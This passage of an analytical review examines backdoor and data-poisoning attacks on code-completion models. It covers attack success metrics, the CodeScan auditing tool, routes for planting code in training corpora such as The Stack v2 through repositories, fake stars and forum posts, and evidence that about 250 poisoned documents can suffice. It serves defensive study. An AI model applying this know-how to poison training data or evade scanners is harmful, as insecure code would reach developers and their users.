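Each figure averages 480 results across four weaknesses and three epochs. At $k=10$ on the smaller model, SIMPLE succeeded in 201 of them, COVERT in 198 and TrojanPuzzle in 98. Hiding the poison from static analysers therefore barely reduced the attacker's success, while withholding part of the payload roughly halved it.

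Even before fine-tuning on poisoned data, the model produced the insecure code within ten suggestions for 12.5% of the path traversal prompts and 2.5% of the SQL prompts, though never for the other two weaknesses. The average across all four was 3.75%, so the poison added about 38 percentage points for SIMPLE and 17 for TrojanPuzzle. A model fine-tuned on clean data alone would have been a better baseline.

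The poison did not noticeably harm the models' ability to predict ordinary code, so general performance was of little use for detecting it. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the poisoned small models solved 14.63% with 50 attempts per problem after three epochs, compared with 17.68% for the cleanly trained one, a difference of about five problems. The poisoned versions of the larger model scored higher than the clean version.

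### Model size, longer training and rare payloads

The larger model was somewhat harder to poison on average. TrojanPuzzle was an exception after one epoch, when it reached 26.88% on the larger model and 18.13% on the smaller one. Two sizes from one family can't establish a trend, and both models are far smaller than current assistants.

More training weakened the attacks. By the third epoch, attack@10 on the smaller model had fallen to 36.88% for SIMPLE, 36.25% for COVERT and 16.88% for TrojanPuzzle. The researchers continued the path traversal trial to ten epochs, and the rates dropped from 72.5%, 77.5% and 52.5% after the second epoch to 45%, 50% and 17.5% after the tenth. They had expected the opposite, because in earlier work on image classifiers, models fit poison more closely as training went on. They offer no explanation. The attacker doesn't control the number of epochs, which is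 an uncertainty the threat model leaves out. But if the company trained for longer to weaken the attack, it would have to pay for the extra epochs, which did not improve the model in general after the second, and a large part of the backdoor would remain.

The same effect may explain some of the benefit of fine-pruning, a repair method that Schuster and colleagues had also tried. Aghakhani and colleagues removed 4% of the relevant neurons from the path traversal models and trained the rest for ten epochs on 10,000 clean files. Attack@10 fell to 55% for SIMPLE, 52.5% for COVERT and 25% for TrojanPuzzle. Continuing to train on the poisoned data had lowered the rates further, though it used far more data. Fine-pruning also depends on having files free of poison. With ten poison files among the 10,000, SIMPLE stayed at 65% and COVERT at 67.5%.

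All three attacks did worst in the cross-site scripting trial. The payload appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for path traversal and 87 for deserialisation, the two trials in which the attacks did best. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to make a model suggest code that was very rare in its training data. Competition from safe code could matter just as much. In the attacker's part of the data, 1,345 files used the safe alternative for cross-site scripting, while only 88 did so for path traversal. Four trials are too few to separate these explanations, but both imply that poisoning works least well where safe practice is nearly universal.

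The researchers also aimed the path traversal attack at a single developer, identified by the author line from Sugar Tensor that Schuster and colleagues had used. Attack@50 averaged 80.83% across the three attacks after one epoch. But every test prompt contained the author line, so the test did not measure how often other developers would have received the payload. Targeted data poisoning had done badly on that measure in 2021.

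### What attack@k measures

Attack@k is modeled on pass@k, the usual score for code models. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs is correct. The extra samples are useful because a programmer with tests can run all $k$ programs and keep one that passes. Developers don't select insecure suggestions this way, yet attack@10 counts a prompt as a full success for the attacker even if nine of the ten suggestions are safe.

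Developers rarely see ten suggestions for one line, let alone fifty. *Knowledge-Aware Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) considers pass@1 especially important because it is closest to practical needs. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) evaluates only up to $k=5$ because it assumes developers mainly use the top five outputs. Both are judgements rather than measurements, but neither supports using a figure at $k=50$ as the main result.

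How often would a single suggestion contain the payload? If every prompt had the same chance $p$ per suggestion, then

$$\text{attack@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of yielding the payload per suggestion, SIMPLE's 41.88% at $k=10$ would imply $p\approx 5.3\%$, and attack@50 should be about 93%. The actual figure was 56.88%, so the prompts must differ a great deal, with some yielding the payload fairly easily and many almost never. For example, if 57% of prompts had a 12.5% chance per suggestion and the rest had none, the rates would be 42% at $k=10$ and 57% at $k=50$, close to the reported figures, and only about 7% at $k=1$.

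This reconstruction is rough because the reported rates average several training runs and take the best of three temperatures. Other mixtures of prompts would fit too. Under the same simplifications, the average single-suggestion rate must be at least the 5.3% of the uniform case, because differences between prompts can only raise it for a given attack@10. It can be at most 41.88%, the attack@10 rate itself, which would require some prompts to produce the payload every time. The attack@10 figure alone can't distinguish these cases, although the assistants would behave very differently.

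A large $k$ can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this for pass@k with two invented sets of three problems. In the first set, a model solves the problems with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90% per attempt, an average of 53%. In the second, the probabilities are 5%, 10% and 25%, an average of 13%. With 20 attempts per problem, the second set scores about 84% and the first 67%, because extra attempts barely help with the 0.1% problem and add little to the other two. By analogy, the attack with the higher attack@50 could be the one that developers encounter less often.

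Newer tests sometimes use smaller values of $k$. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports a test in which a poisoned CodeLlama model produced the main payload in its first output for 3 of 20 prompts, and in at least one of five outputs for 8. The researchers had trained the model on three competing payloads, which weakened the attack, so the gap between 3 and 8 is more informative than either number.

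An untargeted attack can be harmful even if its success rate per suggestion is low. If developers reach the trigger a million times, a rate of 7% produces 70,000 insecure suggestions, and the attacker needs only some of them to end up in software that she can exploit. An attacker who targets one particular company has far fewer chances, so the rate per suggestion matters much more to her.

### Scanning the accepted code

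Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the company scans its training data, but they leave out defences that scan the developer's code after she accepts a suggestion. This is an odd gap, because the attack aims to get insecure code into released software. The Semgrep rule that found the SIMPLE poison would also flag the finished cross-site scripting payload in a developer's project, no matter which of the three attacks put it there.

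Their reason is that the payload need not be insecure. A cloud company could, for example, poison an assistant to recommend its own libraries over its rivals', and a security scanner would not flag the result. This is a fair point about data poisoning in general, but all four of their trials use insecure payloads, and scanning the finished code is an obvious defence against those. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by assuming that the victim can scan both the training data and the generated code, and that the attacker does not know which tools the victim uses.

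### Auditing the finished model

Most companies that use an assistant never see its training data, so they can't filter it, but they can still test the model. The 2026 study of black-box scanning introduced CodeScan, a tool for such testing. Its user can prompt the model and read the output, but can't access the weights or training data and doesn't know the trigger. The user must name the weaknesses to look for and supply a small set of ordinary prompts for each (20 in the tests) that end just before a security choice.

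CodeScan relies on a habit of poisoned models: once the first token of the payload is in place, the model tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. The tool therefore goes through a vocabulary token by token, adds each token to all 20 prompts, and compares the continuations line by line. It ignores differences in variable names and values and sorts the continuations into groups with the same structure. If there are $K$ groups and group $j$ holds a share $w_j$ of the continuations, it calculates the entropy,

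$$H=\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\log_2\frac{1}{w_j},$$

which is highest, at $\log_2 K$, when all the groups are equally large. A group that has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next counts as a shared pattern. If no group qualifies and $H$ exceeds 85% of its maximum, the tool stops following those continuations. It passes the shared code it has found to a language model, GPT-5 mini, which judges whether the code contains the named weakness.

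This second step is necessary because clean models repeat themselves too. For example, a clean model given the word "month" may list the months of the year after every prompt. BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, treats such repetition as evidence of poisoning, and it wrongly flagged 70.37% of the clean models in this study.

The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models, against SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and Yan and colleagues' attack. In the main test, it flagged all 84 poisoned models of about 7 billion parameters and recovered the right payload from 81. It averaged just under an hour per model. Two of the three errors involved TrojanPuzzle. The ordinary prompts did not supply the missing part, so the models produced broken code in its place. In several other TrojanPuzzle cases, the model filled the gap without help from the prompt, perhaps because it had learned enough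 about code to predict the missing part. If so, TrojanPuzzle's drawback for the attacker may be smaller with newer models than it was with CodeGen.

CodeScan also flagged 2 of 27 clean models, or 7.41%. With so few clean models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Even at 7.41%, most alarms would be false if poisoning is rare. If attackers had poisoned 10 models out of 1,000, for example, CodeScan would catch those 10 but also flag about 73 clean ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be genuine.

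The main test poisoned between 1% and 5% of the fine-tuning data, more than Aghakhani and colleagues did. In a separate test with SIMPLE on CodeLlama, the researchers tried rates down to 0.175%. They report that CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack seldom worked, and that no poisoning rate let the attacker both succeed often and escape detection. In this test, however, they gave the scanner the payload's correct first token, which a real user would have to find by searching the vocabulary. With 30,000 tokens and 20 prompts, a complete search would require 600,000 continuations, which a vendor might not allow.

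An attacker can also make payloads harder for the scanner to detect. When the researchers trained one model on three different payloads for the same weakness, CodeScan found two and missed the third, although using three payloads also made the attack less reliable. In another test, they used a payload that GPT-5 mini could not identify correctly. CodeScan recovered the code, but an automatic audit would have missed the weakness, which the researchers recognised only by inspecting the code themselves.

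CodeScan has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and clean models make security mistakes too. One of the security weaknesses in the study is a server that accepts connections on every network interface of a machine. Clean models often suggested a common form of this mistake, presumably learned from tutorials. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to ignore that form because it was not the payload they had planted. A real user wouldn't know which insecure suggestions came from an attacker and which from ordinary bad code. That may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use the assistant, since both lead to insecure software. But the cloud company's poisoned recommendations contain no security weakness, so CodeScan would classify the model as clean.

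## Getting planted code into a training corpus

In the 2021 and 2023 attacks, researchers mixed the poisoned files into the training data themselves. A real attacker can only publish files and wait for someone to collect them. The difficulty of this step depends on which files the builders of training sets keep, though threat models tend to treat it as easy because anyone can open a repository on GitHub. Few builders publish how they select files. The best-documented case is The Stack v2, a public collection of source code.

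### From upload to training set

BigCode, an open research collaboration run by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, released The Stack v2 in 2024 and trained the StarCoder2 models on it. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes the dataset as the current industry standard. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains how BigCode built it in enough detail to follow a planted file through each step.

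The files came from Software Heritage, a non-profit that regularly crawls and archives public repositories. BigCode took the archive's 6 September 2023 edition and extracted the main branch of the most recently crawled version of every GitHub repository. It set no minimum number of stars. At this stage, a planted file only had to be in the main branch when the archive last crawled the repository.

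A planted file already in a dataset snapshot can still reach new models years later, but an attacker who publishes code today can't get it into an existing snapshot. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes one such snapshot, StarcoderData, which comes from an earlier version of The Stack and reflects removal requests only up to 9 February 2023.

BigCode then filtered the files by licence, keeping those with a permissive licence or none and dropping commercial and copyleft code. An attacker can pass this filter with her own repository by choosing a permissive licence or leaving the licence out. The filter matters more if she contributes to somebody else's project, because it excludes any code she gets into a copyleft project.

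Removing near-duplicates is a more serious obstacle. BigCode split each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens and compared the resulting sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

BigCode treated two files as duplicates if $J$ reached about 0.7, and kept one file from each group of duplicates. It estimated $J$ from short fingerprints to avoid comparing every pair. If someone copies a 1,000-token file and inserts a 10-token line, the two versions share 992 of 1,010 distinct sequences, assuming no sequence repeats. That gives $J\approx 0.98$, so BigCode would keep only one. It preferred the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, which would nearly always be the original.

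Deduplication would probably have removed most of the 800 poisoned files in the 2021 attack by Schuster and colleagues, because they were slightly altered copies of files from popular projects and the originals would have been kept instead. Aghakhani and colleagues also started from existing public files and might have had the same problem. Both points are inferences, since neither team ran its poison through a deduplication pipeline. An attacker could avoid the problem by writing each file from scratch, but that would take more work. Ye and colleagues assume that poisoned files survive deduplication.

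BigCode removed duplicates to improve model performance rather than to defend against poisoning. *The Stack* (2022), which introduced the first version of its dataset, found that removing duplicates improved performance every time in experiments with 350-million-parameter models. Companies have the same incentive, so this accidental defence is probably common.

The quality filters do much less. They remove files with extremely long lines, very few letters, large blocks of encoded data, or a notice that a program generated them. Volunteers also inspected the data, but they judged whole file types, and only in languages that BigCode had not already reviewed. Of the 56.93 million Python files left after deduplication, 56.19 million (98.7%) reached the final training set. The dropped files averaged about 56 kilobytes, compared with 3.4 for the rest, so the filters mostly caught large data files.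 A planted file that looks like ordinary Python would pass. A planted Java file would have been less likely to get in, because BigCode cut Java to less than half its volume to balance the languages.

ClamAV, an antivirus program, then compared the files with signatures of known malware and removed 59,442 of 654 million, or 0.009%. The scan would leave in place a line that selects ECB mode, because such a line is not malware, and no other step in the pipeline checks for insecure code.

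Removing personal information could interfere with a targeted attack. BigCode used a model to find and redact names, email addresses and usernames in source code. Both earlier studies singled out the project Sugar Tensor by its author line, which contains an email address. Redaction would have deleted the address from the poison but not from the target's own files, so the model would have had trouble connecting the two. Import lines and company names would presumably not have been redacted.

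Finally, developers could ask BigCode to leave out their code. Ninety-one users and organisations did, and BigCode removed 1,561 repositories. An attacker has no reason to ask, and even when someone does, copies of the code in other repositories stay in the dataset, because the process applies only to individual repositories, according to *StarCoder* (2023), the report on BigCode's previous model.

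### What closed developers disclose

Little is known about how closely commercial training sets resemble The Stack v2. Lozhkov and colleagues observed in 2024 that the companies behind GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose how they developed their models. Even developers who had released their models' weights, such as those of Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder, had not disclosed the training data. JetBrains's account of Mellum is an exception, and GitHub has at least given the number of repositories used to train Copilot's completion model.

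This secrecy is inconvenient for an attacker, who can't check in advance which filters the company will apply to her files. It is worse for everyone else, because if someone finds a poisoned repository, only the company can search its private corpus for it, whereas outsiders can search The Stack v2.

### Repositories, pull requests and forum posts

Ye and colleagues describe an attacker who can plant code through her own repositories, pull requests and forum posts, and can also inflate the code's popularity. They cite evidence only for inflating popularity.

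The evidence is best for publishing a repository, because The Stack v2 took in every GitHub repository that its source archive had crawled. But the 800 files of the 2021 attack would make up only 0.0014% of the corpus's Python files, and an attacker would need about 112,000 files to reach the 0.2% that Aghakhani and colleagues used for fine-tuning. This dilution protects against poisoning only if an attack needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of files.

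An attacker would gain more from a change to a popular project, submitted as a pull request. Once a maintainer merges it, the code is part of a project that almost any corpus will include, and the project's stars count in its favor when BigCode chooses which duplicate to keep. But the maintainer may reject it, as one did with an AI agent's malicious contribution in a test by the UK AI Security Institute in summer 2026.

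Some attackers do get past the maintainers. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) mentions the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, as an example of complex social engineering in open source. That attacker wanted access to computers that ran the software. Someone who could do the same would have more direct uses for that ability than influencing a future language model, so poisoning training data this way may be realistic but unattractive.

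BigCode also collected pull requests, with the discussion around them, as a separate kind of training data. It reduced about 300 million pull requests to 3.3 million, partly by keeping only about 100 from each of the largest projects. It also removed any that nobody had approved or merged, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting a malicious pull request that is ignored.

Forum posts face the weakest checks. BigCode used a copy of Stack Overflow from 14 September 2023 and dropped questions with fewer than three answers. It also trained a classifier to detect questions with mismatched answers, but an insecure answer that fits its question passes this test. BigCode applied neither the malware scan nor deduplication to this source, and Lozhkov and colleagues mention no minimum score for an answer. The training text includes each answer's votes, so the model could in principle learn to give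 unpopular answers less weight. But Stack Overflow supplied only about 10 billion of the 913 billion tokens in the largest StarCoder2 training set, and an attacker who posted hundreds of similar answers would risk attracting the moderators' attention.

### Buying popularity

In 2021, Schuster and colleagues pointed out that about 600 stars put a Python repository among the 5,000 most popular on GitHub. Builders of coding assistants typically chose their training data by star count, and several websites claimed to sell stars, so an attacker could apparently get planted code into a training corpus by buying stars for the repository that contained it.

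Hao He and colleagues later measured the market by searching GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. They looked for accounts that starred one repository and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within 30 days. They found 6 million suspected fake stars. After discarding doubtful cases, they identified 18,617 repositories that had probably run a fake-star campaign, with 3.81 million fake stars among them. The practice surged in 2024. Of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that July, 16.66% had run such a campaign at some point.

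The average campaign involves about 205 fake stars, a third of what the 2021 attacker would have needed. Sellers usually offer batches of 50 or 100, so the attacker would have needed six to twelve batches, which seems feasible. Keeping the repository online is harder. By January 2025, 90.42% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. Most had shown less than ten days of activity. World of Code, a research collection of public code, holds only a small portion of the deleted repositories, so other crawlers may well have missed them too.

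These figures probably make the attacker's position look worse than it is. Judging by their names, most of the deleted repositories were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. People who run such programs notice the damage and complain. A repository of working code with a weak encryption mode would give users much less to complain about. However, He and colleagues found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online, so an attacker might keep her code online but lose the popularity she paid for.

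Fake stars also attract few real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the following month, about a fifth of the effect of genuine stars, and from the third month on the association was negative. This is a problem for someone who wants people to install her software, but a data poisoner needs only a high count on the day the builder selects repositories. A careful builder could use a better signal than the raw count, such as GitHub's own list of trending projects. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories were found on that list, in records that cover five programming languages.

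Stars have also become less important for getting into a corpus. The Stack v2 uses them only to choose between near-duplicates. Copilot's completion model trains on nearly 10 million repositories, some of them internal. The records collected by He and colleagues contain 326 million stars, so if 10 million public repositories each needed a minimum number of stars, that minimum could be at most about 33. The true limit would be far lower because famous projects have thousands of stars, although including stars from before mid-2019, which the records lack, would raise it somewhat. An attacker targeting Copilot would hardly need the 600 stars of 2021.

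### Web pages

Assistants learn from web pages as well as repositories. The Stack v2 includes programming documentation from websites, which BigCode did not scan for malware.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to get chosen content into large web datasets. *Split-view poisoning* works on datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, where each user has to download the content. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and serve new content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. For $60, the researchers could have taken control of roughly 40,000 captioned images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the dataset. *Frontrunning poisoning* targets datasets built by copying a shared site at predictable times. For example, an attacker can edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied, and the edit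 stays in the dataset even if a moderator reverts it minutes later.

The prices are now mainly of historical interest. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted integrity checks, which compare a fingerprint of each download with the original. Split-view poisoning would not work on The Stack v2 anyway, because the dataset identifies each file by a fingerprint of its contents. Frontrunning helps only where someone else can undo the attacker's changes, so an attacker who plants code in her own repository does not need to time her changes.

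Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Since then, a large amount of propaganda has entered one through ordinary publishing. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many language model developers use. In November 2024, it contained 37 articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian news sites. A year later, it contained about 40,000 in English alone. DFRLab expects these articles to distort what models say about Russian foreign policy, but a page count can't show that they have, and even 40,000 pages are a tiny part of an archive of billions. The finding does support the assumption that an outsider can get a large amount of material into a widely used source just by publishing it.

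### Harmful code from production models

Even unpoisoned models suggest insecure code, because they learn from honest programmers' mistakes. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examines hidden vulnerabilities in code datasets such as The Stack v2. Models can also learn from material that criminals wrote to deceive people.

Something like that may have happened in November 2024, when a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case from the published conversation. The user asked for a script to buy tokens on a trading site called pump.fun. The site had no official API, and ChatGPT's script used one that belonged to scammers and sent them the private key to the user's wallet. The script did not work at first, so the user spent several rounds fixing it with ChatGPT's help. Within 30 minutes of running the final version, he had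 lost everything in the wallet.

The scammers had spread documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites. Chen and colleagues believe the scammers wanted both developers and AI systems to find it. The nature of the scam makes it obvious that they wanted to reach developers, but it is a guess that they also had AI systems in mind, because the documentation would have served its purpose even if no language model had read it. Whatever their motives, they used two of the channels on Ye and colleagues' list, and the resulting code reached a user.

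To find out how common this is, Chen and colleagues collected 28,570 pages from lists of known scam sites. They had language models turn each page into ordinary programming requests, then gave over 265,000 of these to four production models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The production models had no access to web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one of three security services considered malicious. The requests all came from scam pages, so the figure doesn't measure how often developers meet such addresses in normal work.

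They also selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious addresses, and tried these deliberately difficult cases on seven models from 2025. The failure rate ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused many of the requests, to 47.3% for DeepSeek-Chat v3.1. A quarter of the requests named a scam site, so a model could have copied the address from the question. Excluding those requests hardly changes the range, which becomes 13.8% to 48.8%.

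Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated the training data. This is the most likely explanation, but they could not inspect the data, and a model can also invent a plausible address that happens to belong to a scammer. Either way, a developer can get a malicious address from a model that nobody tried to poison. Checking each address in generated code against existing blocklists would catch many of them. General safety filters missed most of the malicious programs. OpenAI's flagged none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43%.

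Some people deliberately try to damage models. In January 2026, Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to link to pages of deliberately faulty material, including code, for AI companies' crawlers to collect. According to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, first published in The Register, the story's source works at a major US technology company and asked for anonymity. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider protest movement with similar aims.

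Poison Fountain is deliberate, but unlike the attackers in the earlier studies, its organisers hope to make models worse in general. Ordinary testing would probably expose that damage. Faulty code without a trigger or a particular payload also gives them no control over what any developer sees. The press coverage describes the campaign's aims but offers no evidence that it has affected a model.

No one has publicly confirmed a case in which an attacker inserted vulnerabilities into a production coding assistant through its training data. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because telling a planted suggestion from an ordinary mistake requires tracing it to particular files in the training data and showing that their author meant harm. For most commercial assistants, only the vendor could begin that search.

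## How many planted documents are enough

Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 160 files, or 0.2% of their fine-tuning data. Commercial models learn from far larger corpora, and earlier studies of pre-training typically assumed that the number of poisoned documents would have to grow in proportion. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 documents could install a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

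### The pre-training experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount to separate the effect of data from that of model size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

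The attacker in this experiment wants the model to write gibberish after an unusual tag (the trigger) and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is $\exp(\mathcal{L}/T)$ for a text of $T$ tokens, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the total next-token loss over the text.

Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

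The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. The charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show an increase of 400 to 500 for the two largest models but only about 240 for the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

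Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

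*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a backdoor that makes a model respond "Sure" to harmful requests. In training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the rate of "Sure" responses approached 100% once 20 to 50 examples were poisoned.

### From a share to a count

If an attack requires a fixed share $\rho$ of $n$ training files, the attacker needs $m=\rho n$ poison files. At 0.2%, poisoning a set of 80,000 files takes 160 poison files, and poisoning a set of 100 million takes 200,000. If the attack instead requires a near-constant number of poison files, the larger set still takes only hundreds.

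One person could write a few hundred files. Writing 200,000 that differ enough to survive deduplication would be a large project, and publishing them might attract attention. The attacker may need to publish more files than the attack requires, since some may not be collected. If one file in ten reached the corpus, for example, she would have to publish 2,500 to get 250 in, which is still manageable.

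An individual can therefore plant enough documents for an attack that previously seemed to require an organisation, and a company can't rely on a larger corpus to dilute the poison. A larger corpus may even help the attacker, because it includes text from more places where she can publish.

Anthropic argues that the finding is less useful to attackers than it sounds, because their main difficulty was getting material they control into the training data, and the number of examples mattered less. This is fair for an attacker who has no way to get material into the training data. But for someone who can publish repositories that a crawler will collect, planting 250 files is considerably easier than planting 200,000.

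Aghakhani and colleagues' result fits both rules, since 160 files out of 80,000 is both a count and a share. To show which one matters, a study has to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, as Souly and colleagues did.

### How constant the number is

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their Llama results. With $n$ training examples, of which $m$ are poisoned, the attack success rate is roughly

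$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx 0.86\, n^{-(0.86^{m})}.$$

Setting this to 80% and solving for $m$ gives

$$m=\frac{\ln\!\big(\ln n\,/\,\ln(0.86/0.80)\big)}{\ln(1/0.86)},$$

which is about 30 poisoned examples for $n=1{,}000$ and 34 for $n=100{,}000$. At 100 million it would be only 37, because $n$ enters through the logarithm of a logarithm. That last figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and the researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

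The formula describes the results but doesn't explain them, and theoretical work has so far addressed a different question. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how a model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ grows. It finds that the relative rise in perplexity approximately follows $C\varepsilon^{a}$, where the exponent $a$ changes with model size and training time. The paper does not measure whether a backdoor works, so its theory neither supports nor contradicts a near-constant number of planted documents.

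The number also depends on choices that the attacker doesn't control. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. It also matters how the poison is spread across batches, the groups of samples a model processes between weight adjustments. In one Pythia test, the researchers filled whole batches with poison, and the model needed about four batches of 1,024 samples to learn the German backdoor reliably. They suspect that poison has to appear in a certain number of successive adjustments, so packing it together would waste samples. Shuffling the corpus avoids this problem by spreading an attacker's files across batches.

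Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model learned one from fewer examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the tests at higher counts used a single run each. For code models, the choice of examples also matters. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* compares selection methods and finds that the best one had a higher success rate than the others at very low poisoning rates, with an advantage that grew as the rate fell. An attacker who selects samples well may therefore need fewer files.

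Souly and colleagues also used models that were small by commercial standards. Mellum's training mixture was about 15 times as large as the one in their biggest run. JetBrains sampled Mellum's data repeatedly, so a planted file could appear in the mixture several times. This might help the attacker if the number of exposures matters, but Aghakhani and colleagues found that repeated passes over poisoned data weakened their attacks.

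### Gibberish and insecure code

Gibberish is an odd stand-in for insecure code, because a developer would notice it at once and the model can output any nonsense without learning anything specific. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it directly after pre-training, whereas a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities usually requires further training before anyone can test it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for backdoors in code, which earlier work found harder to install than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that causing gibberish with 250 documents doesn't prove that 250 could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

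The German backdoor is a better comparison because the model has to keep producing sensible text while changing one property of it, much as a poisoned assistant has to write working code with a weak encryption mode. ECB mode may be an easy payload, since it is one short name that unpoisoned models already suggest. A vulnerability that has to fit the logic of each project would be much harder to learn.

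In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues tested small numbers of poisoned samples directly on code models. They fine-tuned three older models to describe Java functions in English. The backdoor made a model give a fixed, reassuring description whenever the function contained a certain line of code that never runs. With 20 poisoned samples among 300,000, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Spectral signatures, a defence that had also done badly in 2021, detected none of the poisoned samples at such low rates.

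This extends the finding to code models, but not to code suggestions. The payload is one memorised sentence, and someone has to put the trigger into the code. The result depended heavily on the training settings. With 0.05% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate on one model exceeded 30% when the model was trained on one example at a time, but was zero with larger batches.

### A rare trigger and an ordinary one

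The trigger is probably the most important difference between the experiments by Souly and colleagues and an attack on a coding assistant. They used an unusual tag and a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. Clean text almost never contains either, so adding more clean text gives the model almost no examples of normal behaviour after the trigger. In the untargeted ECB attack, the trigger is ordinary encryption code, and most clean examples of it contradict the poison.

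A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model suggests each option as often as it appeared in training. If a share $r$ of the $n$ clean files contains the trigger context and makes the secure choice, then $m$ poison files give the payload a probability of

$$p\approx\frac{m}{m+rn}.$$

For a trigger that never occurs in clean files, $r=0$ and the size of the corpus doesn't matter. For an ordinary context, reaching $p=1/2$ requires $m=rn$, so the number of poison files needed is again a share of the corpus. Suppose one clean file in 10,000 selects a secure encryption mode. A set of 80,000 files then contains 8 such examples, and 250 poison files would give the payload a probability of 97%. A set of 100 million files contains 10,000 such examples, and the same 250 poison files would give the payload a probability of 2.4%.

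Real models don't match frequencies this exactly, and an attacker may be satisfied with much less than 50%. But the calculation fits the earlier evidence. The 2021 attack on GPT-2 did best on a decision that few repositories contained, and the 2023 attacks did worst where the safe alternative was most common. Wang and colleagues also found that triggers made of tokens rare in the training data worked better.

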